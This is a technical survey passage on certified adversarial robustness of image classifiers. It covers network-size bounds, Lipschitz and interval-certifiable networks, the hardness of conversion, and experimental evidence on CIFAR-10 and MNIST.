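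If the classes are only assumed to be separated, even ordinary classification can require a network of exponential size, so the worst case could be an unnatural one. The main theorem therefore covers linearly separable classes, for which ordinary classification takes a single neuron. Robust classification of these classes can still require exponential size, however small the perturbation radius.

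For example, let the first $d-1$ coordinates of each input be zeros and ones, giving $2^{d-1}$ corners of a cube. Assign each corner an arbitrary label $y=\pm1$, and set the last coordinate to $yt$ for a tiny $t>0$. The sign of the last coordinate separates the classes perfectly. But an attacker who can change each coordinate by up to $t$ can set the last one to 0 on every input, so the classifier must determine the label from the corner alone. There are $2^{2^{d-1}}$ ways to assign the labels. An architecture with $p$ parameters of 32 bits each can produce at most $2^{32p}$ networks, so it can classify correctly under this attack for every assignment only if $p\ge2^{d-1}/32$. At $d=30$ this lower bound is about 17 million parameters, even though inputs from opposite classes are always at least 1 apart in $\ell_\infty$ distance.

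Li and colleagues conjecture that limited expressive power, rather than the training method, causes the low robust test accuracy seen in practice. Their theorems don't establish this, because the lower bound applies to the hardest tasks of a given kind and many others of that kind are easy. For example, one neuron is also robust if a wide gap runs along the flat boundary. Nobody has shown that natural images resemble a cube with arbitrary labels on its corners.

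Images may also have far fewer degrees of freedom than pixels. For data on a $k$-dimensional surface, Li and colleagues prove that a network size exponential in $k$ is sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary. Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates of $k$ slightly above 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. If the size doubled with each dimension, a network would need about a thousand parameters for $k=10$ and a trillion for $k=40$. If the size grew fivefold, it would need about ten million and $10^{28}$. The theorems do not fix this growth rate, so we cannot use them to determine whether practical networks are large enough.

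### The size of Lipschitz networks

Approximating every Lipschitz function takes a network of size exponential in the dimension $d$, even without a norm constraint. To see this for the $\ell_\infty$ norm, choose $K$ points in $[0,1]^d$ that are at least $4\varepsilon$ apart, and center a cone of slope 1 and height $2\varepsilon$ or $-2\varepsilon$ on each. The cones don't overlap, so each of the $2^K$ choices of signs gives a 1-Lipschitz function. A network within $\varepsilon$ of such a function has the right sign at every chosen point, so an architecture with 32-bit parameters needs at least $K/32$ parameters to approximate all of these functions. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, three points fit along each axis, so $K=3^d$. For $d=10$, $K$ is 59,049, and for CIFAR-10 images it is more than $10^{1465}$.

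*A Closed-Form Formula for Consistent Lipschitz Regression on Metric Spaces* (Hong, Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) proves a general version. It measures a class by its fat-shattering dimension, the largest number of points at which its functions can realise every pattern of high and low values with a fixed gap. Any class of $L$-Lipschitz functions that approximates all bounded $L$-Lipschitz functions to within $\varepsilon$ has a fat-shattering dimension of order at least $(L/\varepsilon)^d$.

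Norm-constrained GroupSort networks have to meet this lower bound too, but their known upper bound is much higher. Tanielian and colleagues show that for $d\ge2$, a MaxMin network under the constraints of the GroupSort theorem can approximate any function on $[0,1]^d$ that is 1-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm to within $\varepsilon$ with

$$\text{depth } O\!\left(d^2\log_2\frac{2\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}\right)\qquad\text{and}\qquad O\!\left(\Big(\frac{2\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{d^2}\right)\text{ neurons}.$$

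For unconstrained ReLU networks, they cite a bound by Yarotsky of order $\varepsilon^{-d}$, up to a logarithmic factor, for continuously differentiable functions. The exponent is $d$ rather than the $d^2$ in the GroupSort expression. At $d=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, omitting constants, the GroupSort expression is about $10^{180}$ and Yarotsky's is about $10^{10}$.

The larger exponent comes from the proof's construction, which replaces the target with a piecewise linear function and writes that function as a maximum of minima. A function with $m$ pieces may require up to $(m/\sqrt2)^{2d}$ groups in this formula, and $m$ itself grows exponentially with $d$.

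For the $\ell_\infty$ norm there is a construction without this step. Cover $[0,1]^d$ with $K$ boxes of radius $\varepsilon$, with centers $x_1,\dots,x_K$, and take

$$g(x)=\min_k\big(f(x_k)+\|x-x_k\|_\infty\big)-\varepsilon.$$

Since $f$ is 1-Lipschitz, it lies below every cone $f(x_k)+\|x-x_k\|_\infty$. The cone from the nearest center is at most $2\varepsilon$ above $f$, so $g$ stays within $\varepsilon$ of $f$ everywhere. Each distance is a maximum of $2d$ linear functions $\pm(x_i-x_{k,i})$, whose absolute weights sum to 1, so a MaxMin network can compute $g$ within the $\infty$-norm constraint. It needs about $4dK$ neurons, where $K$ is about $(2\varepsilon)^{-d}$. At $d=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$ this is roughly 400 million. The comparison with $10^{180}$ is not quite fair, because more functions are 1-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm than in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, but it does show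 that the norm constraint alone doesn't make the square in the exponent necessary.

Hong and colleagues use a closely related formula, the midpoint between the lowest upper cone and the highest lower cone. It achieves an error of order $N^{-1/d}$ from $N$ noise-free values, and a ReLU network with order $N$ nonzero parameters computes it exactly. The network has the right Lipschitz constant, but its layers cannot all satisfy the norm constraint, for the same reason that ReLU layers fail on $|x|$. Computing the maxima and minima with MaxMin layers instead removes the problem in the $\ell_\infty$ case.

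If the target is already piecewise linear with $m$ convex pieces, Tanielian and colleagues prove that a network needs at most $3m^2+m-1$ neurons, whatever the dimension. For the four-piece "W", this bound is 51, but the network given earlier has only eight neurons. For functions of one input, they also prove a lower bound, which is $\frac e2\ln m$ at the most favourable depth. With 100 pieces, the upper bound is 30,099 and the lower bound is about 6.

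Sorting more values at once reduces depth but not width. For $d=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, a MaxMin network needs about 30 layers to compute the function $g$ above, while the three-layer FullSort networks of Cohen and colleagues can compute it with two sorts. One way is to add a large bias to each cone's linear functions, with a different bias for each cone, so that the first sort keeps the cones in separate blocks. The maximum of each block is then in a known position, so the next layer can select these maxima and remove the biases, and the second sort finds the smallest. But the first sort has to handle all $2dK$ linear functions, about 195 million values here.

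The exponential growth also limits GroupSort networks outside classification. *Deep backward multistep high-order regression methods* (Han, Ji and Xv, 2026) uses them to approximate solutions of high-dimensional differential equations. Han, Ji and Xv note that the required network sizes depend on the dimension, so their error bound does not show that the method avoids this growth.

### The size of interval-certifiable networks

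Baader and colleagues' proof that interval-certifiable networks exist places bumps on rectangles of a grid. The possible rectangles are easy to count. With $M$ grid steps along an axis there are $M+1$ grid lines, and a side of a rectangle runs from one line to the same line or a later one. This gives $(M+1)(M+2)/2$ possible sides, and with $d$ inputs at most

$$\left(\frac{(M+1)(M+2)}{2}\right)^{d}$$

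bumps for each slice of the target. For $M=10$ and $d=2$ there are $66^2=4{,}356$. For CIFAR-10 images, with $d=3{,}072$, there are about $10^{5590}$. Ten steps is no extravagant choice here: a similar calculation for the cone classifier from earlier, which certifies 95% of CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, gives $M=13$.

The grid has only $M^d$ cells but about $M^{2d}/2^d$ rectangles, because two opposite corners determine each rectangle. The theorem requires good bounds on rectangles of every size.

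Baader and colleagues' count works out to $6d-1$ ReLUs per bump, but their formula for the minimum uses four ReLUs per comparison, which brings the total to $10d-3$. Wang and colleagues also report $10d-3$ for that construction, and their own bump needs $4d+2$. For two inputs and $M=10$, each slice needs 74,052 ReLUs with Baader and colleagues' bumps and 43,560 with Wang and colleagues'.

These numbers are upper bounds calculated from one construction. Even this construction can work with fewer bumps. If one rectangle on the list lies inside another, the inner rectangle's bump is redundant, because any box that fits into the inner rectangle also fits into the outer one.

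Classification at a fixed radius requires much less. It only needs good bounds on the boxes of radius $r$ around the inputs, and a simpler bump suffices. For a rectangle with sides $[p_i,q_i]$ and a distance $\gamma>0$, let

$$\varphi(x)=R\Big(1-\frac1\gamma\sum_{i=1}^d\big(R(x_i-q_i)+R(p_i-x_i)\big)\Big).$$

On a box inside the rectangle, all the inner ReLUs are zero and interval analysis returns $[1,1]$. If a box is at least $\gamma$ away from the rectangle along some coordinate, one inner ReLU is at least $\gamma$ on the whole box and interval analysis returns $[0,0]$. The bump uses $2d+1$ ReLUs.

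To certify a training set, one puts such a bump on the box around each example and scores each class by the sum of its bumps. If boxes of different classes are at least $\gamma$ apart, then on the box around any example the right class scores at least 1 and the others score exactly 0. At radius 8/255, this takes about 290 million ReLUs for the 95% of CIFAR-10 training images that are well separated (about 47,500 images). The number of parameters is of order $Nd$, the same as in Li and colleagues' upper bound for robust fitting without certificates. Like the cone classifier, the network only memorises its examples.

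The same bump works for the sets $A$ and $B$ of all possible inputs, when they are $2\varepsilon$ apart in the $\ell_\infty$ norm and the radius is $r=c\varepsilon$:

1. Divide $[0,1]^d$ into cells of width $s=(1-c)\varepsilon$.
2. For every cell that contains a point of $A$, place a bump on the box of radius $r+s/2$ around the cell's center.
3. Add the bumps and predict class $A$ if the sum exceeds $\frac12$.

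The box of radius $r$ around any point of $A$ lies inside the rectangle of its cell's bump, so the lower bound on the sum is at least 1. The box around any point of $B$ is at least $2\varepsilon-2r-s=(1-c)\varepsilon$ away from all the rectangles, so with $\gamma=(1-c)\varepsilon$ the bounds there are $[0,0]$. Interval analysis therefore certifies every input of both classes. The number of bumps is at most about $((1-c)\varepsilon)^{-d}$. This is again the growth rate that Li and colleagues found sufficient for robustness alone. If the data lie on a $k$-dimensional surface, only the cells that meet the surface need bumps, so the number of bumps grows exponentially with $k$ instead of $d$.

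So in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, requiring interval certificates at a fixed radius does not noticeably worsen the known upper bounds for robust classification. The extra squaring in Baader and colleagues' construction comes from requiring good bounds on boxes of all sizes.

### Converting a given network

An engineer who already has an accurate and robust network may want to turn it into an interval-certifiable one. Wang and colleagues study how much computation this takes, through a simpler task that they call range approximation. The input is a network $f$ from $[0,1]^d$ to $[0,1]$ with minimum $l$ and maximum $u$, and the task is to find numbers $a\le b$ with

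$$[\,l+\delta,\;u-\delta\,]\subseteq[a,b]\subseteq[\,l-\delta,\;u+\delta\,].$$

This task is the interval approximation condition for one box, the whole cube, and any method of finding $a$ and $b$ is allowed. If $\delta\ge\frac12$, the answer $a=b=\frac12$ is valid for every network. For every $\delta<\frac12$, the task is at least as hard as deciding whether a Boolean formula can be satisfied, which is the standard NP-complete problem.

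The proof encodes formulas as networks. Take

$$(\neg X_1\vee X_2\vee X_3)\wedge(X_1\vee\neg X_3\vee X_4).$$

Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and $\neg X$ becomes $1-x$. The network uses a step function that returns 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise. It computes "or" by applying the step function to the sum of a clause's three terms minus $\frac12$, and "and" by applying it to the sum of the two clause outputs minus $\frac32$. The input $(1,1,0,0)$ makes both clauses true, so the network outputs 1.

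Actual activations only approximate steps, and the inputs may lie strictly between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues handle both problems by passing each term through an activation, so that it counts as true only if it is above 0.6. Since $x$ and $1-x$ cannot both be above 0.6, an intermediate value never makes a variable and its negation true together. They choose the last activation so that the network's maximum is above $\frac12+\delta$ if the formula can be satisfied and at most $\frac12-\delta$ if it cannot, so an approximate range is enough to tell the two cases apart. A similar encoding shows that the task is also as hard as deciding whether a formula is always true, the standard problem for the class coNP.

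Wang and colleagues classify range approximation as "$\Delta_2$-intermediate", including in the final 2022 version of their paper. This means it is at least as hard as every problem in NP and coNP, but no harder than the problems in $\Delta_2$, a class one level higher in the standard hierarchy. The upper bound assumes finite-precision inputs and a network that runs in polynomial time. Their definition of $\Delta_2$ is broader than the usual one, which covers problems that a polynomial-time program can solve with access to an NP solver. Range approximation also belongs to this narrower class, because a program can use binary search, querying the solver on whether the output ever exceeds $\frac12$, then $\frac14$ or $\frac34$, and so on. At $\delta=0.1$, this takes three queries for the maximum and three for the minimum.

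Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time program can turn every network into one that interval-approximates it with $\delta<\frac12$. If such a program existed, running interval analysis once on the converted network over the whole cube would solve range approximation, and therefore every problem in NP, in polynomial time. The same argument holds for any other relaxation that takes polynomial time to compute.

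Wang and colleagues conclude that it is hard to construct a provably robust network even from a robust one. This conclusion is too strong for a finite list of inputs. If the given network is robust at radius $r$ on the list, the radius-$r$ boxes around inputs with different predictions cannot overlap. Running the network once on each input and putting a bump on its box then quickly yields an interval-certifiable network with the same predictions on the list. The hard part is preserving the original network's behaviour on inputs outside the list.

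Conversion can also be hard when the resulting network is small. For a formula that cannot be satisfied, Wang and colleagues' network can have an output close to 0 on the whole cube, and then the constant 0 interval-approximates it. This counterpart is about as small as a network can be, but knowing that it is correct requires knowing that the formula has no solution.

The same encoding does limit size if a single network must handle all formulas. Some inputs describe which clauses the formula contains, and the others give the values of its variables. A network of moderate size can evaluate every formula in this way. Suppose that a network of moderate size, with weights of moderate length, interval-approximates this function. Fixing the inputs for the clauses and letting the variables range over $[0,1]$ gives a box, and the upper bound on that box shows whether the formula has a solution.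 Small circuits could then solve an NP-complete problem for all formulas of a given length, which complexity theorists widely doubt. If they are right, some functions have small networks but no small interval approximation. This conditional limit also applies to every relaxation that is fast to compute.

No general lower bound on size specific to interval certification appears to be known. Mirman and colleagues proved limits, but these concern exact bounds or networks with one hidden layer. Proving a specific bound would require showing that, for some tasks, every interval-certifiable network is large, while a tighter but still fast relaxation can certify a small one.

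## Whether Lipschitz networks lose accuracy because of what they can express

The theorems so far go a long way towards an argument that Lipschitz networks do not lose accuracy for lack of expressive power:

1. An accurate classifier exists that is robust at the radius in question.
2. Lipschitz networks can approximate it closely enough to keep its certificates.
3. A network of practical size is enough for this.
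4. So if a trained Lipschitz network falls short, the cause is the training or the data.

If the first three steps are all true, the approximation error is close to zero, and only estimation and optimisation error remain. There is experimental evidence on each of the three steps.

### How far apart image classes lie

Not everyone accepts the first step. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a task in which every highly accurate classifier is easy to fool, and suggested that accuracy and robustness may conflict in general. In their task, one feature equals the label except for occasional flips, and many weaker features vary around $r$ for one class and around $-r$ for the other. An attacker who can change every feature by $2r$ can make the weaker features of one class look like those of the other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that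 this conflict needs perturbations as large as the distance between the class averages, while real images of different classes lie much farther apart than the usual radii. They measured the smallest $\ell_\infty$ distances in four datasets:

| Dataset | Two training images of different classes | Test image and training image of different classes | Usual radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
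| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

A classifier can be correct and robust at radius $r$ on two images of different classes only if the images are at least $2r$ apart. All four datasets meet this condition after Yang and colleagues excluded a few images. For example, one SVHN picture occurs twice, once with the label 1 and once with the label 5. SVHN meets the condition by the smallest factor, with a separation of 0.094 where 0.062 is required.

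Most Lipschitz networks have Euclidean certificates, and the table is not quite enough for these. A radius of 36/255 requires a Euclidean distance of at least 0.282 between images of different classes, and an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 0.212 guarantees only 0.212. However, Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, trained a 1-Lipschitz network that certifies almost every CIFAR-10 training image at a Euclidean radius of 1. If two such images of different classes were less than 2 apart, the network would have to give their midpoint both labels. So almost all training images of different classes are at least 2 apart, about seven times the required distance.

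Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only samples, and that the classes could come very close elsewhere in the underlying distribution. Such cases must be rare, though, because none of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images lies within 0.062 of a training image from another class. With 95% confidence, at most about 3 in 10,000 new images do. Prach and Lampert give another reason to believe that a robust classifier exists: people classify these images accurately, and small perturbations do not mislead them.

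### A robust rule that no one can learn

Even if a robust classifier exists, it may be impossible to learn from the data. Prach and Lampert prove this using a cube with arbitrary labels on its corners, the same kind of task that Li and colleagues used to show that robust networks may need exponential size. For a training set of 50,000 examples, the size of CIFAR-10's, their cube has 22 dimensions and about 4.2 million corners.

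As in Li and colleagues' version, the sign of one tiny extra feature gives the label, but an attacker can erase that feature, so a robust classifier has to label the corners correctly without it. The training set contains at most 1.2% of the corners' labels. Averaged over all possible labellings, any learner is right on only half of the other corners, so its robust accuracy is at most 50.6%.

This is compatible with the four-step argument, whose fourth step allows for a shortage of data, but it shows that the shortage can be impossible to fix. Prach and Lampert also prove an upper bound on the amount of data needed. If a classifier exists that is robust at $\ell_\infty$ radius $\delta$ on inputs in $[0,1]^d$, then $37\lceil1/\delta\rceil^d$ training examples are enough for a nearest-neighbour classifier to reach 99% robust accuracy at radius $\delta/2$. For CIFAR-10 images and $\delta/2 =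 8/255$, this is about $10^{3700}$ examples.

Prach and Lampert tested whether CIFAR-10 resembles the cube by splitting the images into principal components, which are perpendicular directions in pixel space ordered by how much the images vary along them. They trained an ordinary network and a 1-Lipschitz network on only some of the 3,072 components, with certificates at Euclidean radius 36/255.

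| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network, test accuracy | 1-Lipschitz, certified on training images | 1-Lipschitz, certified on test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 64% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 89% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 65% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 93% | 62% |

The components from 513 upwards contain only 2% of the variance, but an ordinary network can classify 85% of new images correctly from them alone. The Lipschitz network cannot use them, because a small perturbation can cancel such faint variation. So CIFAR-10 does have features like the tiny one in the cube task.

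CIFAR-10 only partly resembles the cube, because it also has robust features that generalise, which the cube lacks. In the fourth row, the strong features fit the training images but carry over poorly to new ones, much like the corners of the cube. Prach and Lampert obtained that row by removing components 17 to 512. With these put back and the faint components removed, the network certifies 61% of the test images, almost as many as with all the components.

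### Matching a decision boundary and certifying it

For the second step, *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) starts from the fact that every ordinary network $g$ has some Lipschitz constant $L$, so $g/L$ is 1-Lipschitz. Dividing all the scores by the same positive number does not change which one is highest, so $g/L$ makes the same predictions as $g$ and is robust at the same radii.

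In a ReLU network, we can do this rescaling layer by layer. Since $R(cz)=cR(z)$ for every $c>0$, we can divide each weight matrix by its norm and shrink the biases to match, which only shrinks the output by a constant factor. So even norm-constrained ReLU networks, which in the $\infty$-norm cannot approximate $|x|$, can produce every decision boundary that ordinary ReLU networks can. For example, $\frac12|x|-\frac14$ satisfies the constraint and has the same sign as $|x|-\frac12$ everywhere. But at $x=2$ the boundary is 1.5 away, and the certified radius is only 0.75. Rescaling preserves a network's clean accuracy and true robustness, but can make its certificates too small to be useful.

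Good certificates require a better function with the same boundary. Béthune and colleagues use the signed distance function, which is the distance to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. It is 1-Lipschitz, and its certificates are the largest that this boundary allows. By the GroupSort theorem, some network stays within any chosen $\eta$ of this function, and that network's certificates are at most $\eta$ smaller than these. This establishes the second step for two classes, under that theorem's constraints.

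Béthune and colleagues define their networks by these constraints but train networks with orthogonal weight matrices. The trained networks need not belong to the defined class, although Béthune and colleagues write that they do. For example, a 45° rotation matrix is orthogonal, but the absolute values in each of its rows sum to $\sqrt2$, and the theorem allows at most 1 after the first layer. Universality is still unproven for the networks in their experiments, as it is for most others with Euclidean certificates.

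In practice, these networks can fit very complicated labels. When Béthune and colleagues gave the images in CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes) random labels, one network reached 99.96% training accuracy. Another learned the signed distance to a snowflake curve that is almost a fractal. But the random-label result concerns clean accuracy, which the Lipschitz constraint does not limit, by the rescaling argument.

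### What the loss asks for

If the constraint leaves clean accuracy untouched, it is odd that Lipschitz networks so often have poor clean accuracy. Béthune and colleagues blame a default setting of the loss function. For labels $y=\pm1$ and a single score $f(x)$, the usual cross-entropy loss is

$$\ell_\tau=\log\big(1+e^{-\tau y f(x)}\big),$$

where most software sets the temperature parameter $\tau$ to 1. An ordinary network can make this loss as small as it likes by enlarging its scores. A 1-Lipschitz network cannot, because its scores can't grow faster than distances in the input.

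A correct prediction whose score is just large enough for a radius of 36/255 has $yf(x)=0.141$. With $\tau=1$, its loss is 0.63, compared with 0.69 for a score of 0, which favors neither class, and 0.77 for a wrong prediction with a score of the same size. Enlarging a margin that is already sufficient then reduces the loss about as much as correcting an error. With $\tau=100$, the loss is below $10^{-6}$ for the correct prediction and about 14 for the wrong one, so training concentrates on the errors.

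As the temperature $\tau$ approaches zero, the best function is the one with the largest average value of $yf(x)$. Béthune and colleagues prove that such a function can misclassify almost half of all inputs, even if the classes do not overlap. In one example, each class has a large cluster and a small one with a tenth of the examples, and at low $\tau$ the network does not fit the small clusters. With a well-chosen temperature, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The hinge loss's margin parameter controls the same trade-off.

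Prach and Lampert trained one architecture at both extremes by changing a constant $t$ in the loss, which divides the scores by their standard deviation plus $t$. At $t=0$, the overall size of the scores does not affect the loss, so training does not encourage large margins. At $t=\frac1{10}$, small scores remain small after the division, so the network has to enlarge them to reduce the loss.

| Setting | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at 36/255 |
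|---|---|---|
| $t=0$ | 93.2% | 0.0% |
| $t=\frac1{10}$ | 76.8% | 61.7% |

Both rows use the same architecture, so neither its layers nor its Lipschitz constraint prevents it from classifying new images well. It loses 16 points of clean accuracy only when the loss also penalizes small margins. Prach and Lampert found no setting that gave both high clean accuracy and large margins.

### The product bound as a bias

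A norm constraint applies to the weights and only indirectly to the function, so it can favour some functions over others with the same Lipschitz constant. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) study this effect in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* for the product of the layers' norms, which is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. Earlier researchers found that the product overestimates this constant by factors from about 100 to more than $10^{20}$ in networks trained without regard to the product. Kuang and colleagues argue that most of this overestimate disappears if training penalises the product.

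The reason is that many different weights give the same function. In the earlier example, one layer stretched the first coordinate by a factor of 10 and shrank the second by the same factor, and the next layer undid this. If the factor is $a$ instead of 10, the two layers together still compute the identity, and the product bound is $a^2$. A penalty on the product can therefore move $a$ from 10 to 1, which lowers the bound from 100 to the true Lipschitz constant of 1 without changing any prediction. Kuang and colleagues prove that for deep linear networks that compute the identity, the bound is exact if and only if each layer stretches all directions equally. The penalty thus biases training towards such layers.

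ReLU makes this difficult because it outputs zero for every negative input, so changes among those inputs are lost. Kuang and colleagues replaced it with two functions, $\cos x$ and $\sin x$, both applied at every neuron. Their slopes are $-\sin x$ and $\cos x$, and since $\sin^2x+\cos^2x=1$, the pair preserves the length of every small change. On MNIST, with ten Lipschitz bounds between 10 and 100, they compared this activation with ReLU and with four kinds of layer that satisfy a Lipschitz bound by construction.

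The new activation had the lowest training loss at seven of the ten bounds. At the three tightest, a residual ReLU design of the kind that *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* analyses did better. Plain ReLU layers with the same penalty had six times the new activation's loss at a bound of 10, but less than twice its loss at 100. This fits the theory of norm-constrained ReLU networks, which lose expressive power when the bound is tight and can leave part of a loose bound unused.

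The training losses ranged over six orders of magnitude, but the test accuracy of every method at every bound was between 98.05% and 98.79%. Kuang and colleagues do not report certified accuracy for these networks, so the experiment cannot show whether better optimisation would also improve the certificates.

A second experiment suggests more clearly that 1-Lipschitz networks can miss good 1-Lipschitz functions. Kuang and colleagues trained networks to compress MNIST images to a few numbers and reconstruct them, with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in a norm that each network could learn. The best linear method, which projects onto principal components, is also 1-Lipschitz. MaxMin networks did no better than this method. At 32 numbers, both had a reconstruction error of 17.24 (in thousandths), while networks with the new activation reached 13.28. MaxMin networks may have failed because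 training got stuck at the linear solution or because these particular networks could not represent a better one. No universality theorem settles which, because the output here is a whole image and the proofs for Euclidean distances cover only functions with a single output.

### Fitting the training images

The third step is about size, and can be tested by checking whether a network of practical size can certify its own training images. Huster and colleagues' norm-penalised ReLU networks could not, even on MNIST, and they concluded that the networks lacked expressive power. Modern Lipschitz networks no longer have this problem. Prach and Lampert trained a convolutional network and a fully connected one on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 passes through the data, without the usual random crops and flips, and with a loss targeting the margin needed at radius 1. Both fitted the training images robustly,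 and the fully connected one certified nearly all of them even at radius 1. Both did much worse on test images at every radius. With crops and flips and the usual loss, the convolutional network in the table above certified 93% of its training images and 62% of the test images at radius 36/255.

Prach and Lampert conclude that capacity is not the current bottleneck. They add that the networks have enough capacity for the present amount of training data, which need not be enough for the whole distribution of images. A short calculation shows how much this caveat matters. For any one network in the class $\mathcal F$, the certified accuracy on a random training set is, on average, the same as on new images. The network that best fits the training set does at least as well on it. Therefore

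$$\mathbb E\big[\text{best certified training accuracy in }\mathcal F\big]\;\ge\;A_{\mathcal F}.$$

Training accuracy is an upper limit on what the class can achieve on new images. Low training accuracy means that either the class is too weak or training has failed. If training accuracy is close to 100%, the approximation error may be zero or very large, because a network can memorise 50,000 images without being able to represent a rule that works for all other images.

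The same reasoning applies to an experiment by Yang and colleagues. To show that ordinary architectures can be both accurate and robust, they let the networks train on the test images too. On CIFAR-10, such a network classified 99.99% of the test images correctly under attack. This proves that the architecture can fit those images, but it is weak evidence of how the network would perform on images it has not seen.

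Larger networks help once there is enough data to train them. On the original CIFAR-10 images, enlarging LipNeXt lowered its certified accuracy, which points to estimation error. With generated images added, Hu and colleagues' 512-million-parameter network certified 81.7% of the test images, compared with 79.2% for the one with 256 million.

BRONet's loss function is based on the assumption that capacity is scarce even without extra data. Brau and colleagues describe the loss as reducing the pressure on training examples whose margin already exceeds the target, so that the optimiser does not use capacity on them. The two views can be reconciled, because a network that certifies 93% of its randomly cropped and flipped training images still has some left to fit, but fitting them cannot close the 31-point gap between training and test images.

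Ordinary networks can have this gap too. Yang and colleagues trained such networks adversarially on CIFAR-10 at $\ell_\infty$ radius 0.031 and tested them with a ten-step attack. Accuracy under attack was about 93% on training images and 44% on test images. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training to prevent overfitting, narrowed the gap for a related method from 43 to 26 points. Most of the narrowing came from lower training accuracy, which fell by about 12 points, while test accuracy rose by less than 4.

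Béthune and colleagues were more optimistic about overfitting. Their bound on the number of examples needed to train 1-Lipschitz networks with a given margin does not depend on the size of the network, so they write that one can train "enormous" networks without risking overfitting. Experiments with LipNeXt and experiments by Prach and Lampert contradict this. A bound that holds for every network size can still require far too many examples, because the class of all 1-Lipschitz functions can realise every labelling of a set of points whose size grows exponentially with the input dimension.

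### More data

If the estimation error is large, more data should help. Prach and Lampert trained on random subsets of CIFAR-10, with proportionally more passes over smaller subsets so that every network received the same amount of computation. Certified accuracy rose by about 5 points per doubling of the training set, the figure cited earlier. Longer training on a fixed dataset helped much less, and its benefit levelled off. After long training, the convolutional and fully connected networks performed about equally well, although convolutions help greatly in ordinary image classification.

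The gain per doubling cannot stay the same forever. On CIFAR-100 certified accuracy hardly rises at first, and on MNIST it flattens as it approaches 100%. In between it grows with the logarithm of the number of examples, and Prach and Lampert offer a simple explanation for this. Suppose that the prediction for a test image depends only on its few nearest training images. The $n$-th training image then has a chance of order $1/n$ of being among them, and going from $n$ to $2n$ images adds

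$$\frac1{n+1}+\frac1{n+2}+\dots+\frac1{2n}\approx\ln 2$$

times a constant, whatever $n$ is. The distances between images also suggest how slow this route is. They shrink as if the images had about 28 dimensions, so doubling the dataset brings the nearest neighbour only about 2.5% closer. To have a neighbour within a distance of about 1, Prach and Lampert estimate, one would need at least $10^{31}$ images.

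Generated images are easier to obtain than real ones but improve accuracy less. A million of them enlarge CIFAR-10 about twentyfold, or more than four doublings. If each doubling added 5 points, as with real images, accuracy would rise by over 20 points, but Brau and colleagues report gains that reach about 8 points in some cases. Prach and Lampert report that the best 1-Lipschitz network of the time reached 78.1% with a million generated images, but its developers had filtered them with another network trained on 940 million images. The improvement therefore came partly from information that CIFAR-10 does not contain.

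Prach and Lampert also added generated images without enlarging their 1-Lipschitz networks, and the gains eventually diminished. They suggest that the quality of the images may be partly responsible. Their results for randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image with an ordinary network and takes the most frequent answer, make this less likely to be the whole explanation. The estimated certified accuracy of that method kept improving well with the same generated images. As Brau and colleagues explain, the smoothed scores also have a known Lipschitz constant after a suitable transformation. So the images still contained something to learn, and a Lipschitz function could represent at least some of it. The gains of the 1-Lipschitz networks more probably diminished because of their fixed size, the constraints on their layers or their training, and the first two of these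 are limits on expressive power. The comparison is not exact, since Prach and Lampert estimated the smoothed classifier's accuracy from 1,000 noisy copies per image and did not compute a guarantee.

Robustness takes a lot of computation even without a Lipschitz constraint or certificate. Brau and colleagues cite work by Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained adversarially on 300 million generated images in the style of CIFAR-10, using more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, and reached 74% accuracy under attack. Their fitted trend levels off at about 90%, which they predict would take around $10^{30}$ operations to reach.

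## Whether interval-trained networks lose accuracy because of training

Baader and colleagues interpret their approximation theorem to mean that if training fails to find an accurate interval-certifiable network, the network was too small or the optimiser failed. Too little training data could also be the cause. Mirman and colleagues instead blame the limits of interval analysis that they proved, and write that the approximation theorem contradicts the gap seen in practice.

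### What the impossibility results can explain

Mirman and colleagues' main theorem rules out what they call complete provability, which requires certificates at every radius below the largest possible one. Researchers measure certified accuracy at one fixed radius, usually far below that limit, so this theorem cannot explain the gap. Mirman and colleagues also have a theorem for fixed radii, but it covers only networks with one hidden layer.

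Measurements also count against their explanation. For the *CTBENCH* benchmark, presented at ICML 2025, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained the same seven-layer convolutional network with six certified training methods. They tuned every method and certified the resulting networks with MN-BAB, a complete verifier based on branch-and-bound.

| Dataset and $\ell_\infty$ radius | Ordinary training, clean | Interval training, clean | Interval training, certified | Best of the six, certified |
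|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.50% | 98.87% | 98.26% | 98.52% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50% | 98.54% | 93.80% | 93.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27% | 67.49% | 55.99% | 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27% | 48.51% | 35.28% | 35.41% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96% | 26.77% | 19.82% | 27.73% |

On MNIST at radius 0.1, the certified accuracy of plain interval training is just over one percentage point below the clean accuracy of ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, the gap is 56 points. The small gap on MNIST suggests that interval analysis can handle at least some non-trivial datasets.

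At 8/255, the interval-trained network's accuracy under attack is 35.48%, only 0.2 points above its certified accuracy. Almost all of the loss is therefore in the trained network itself, as with AD-CERT.

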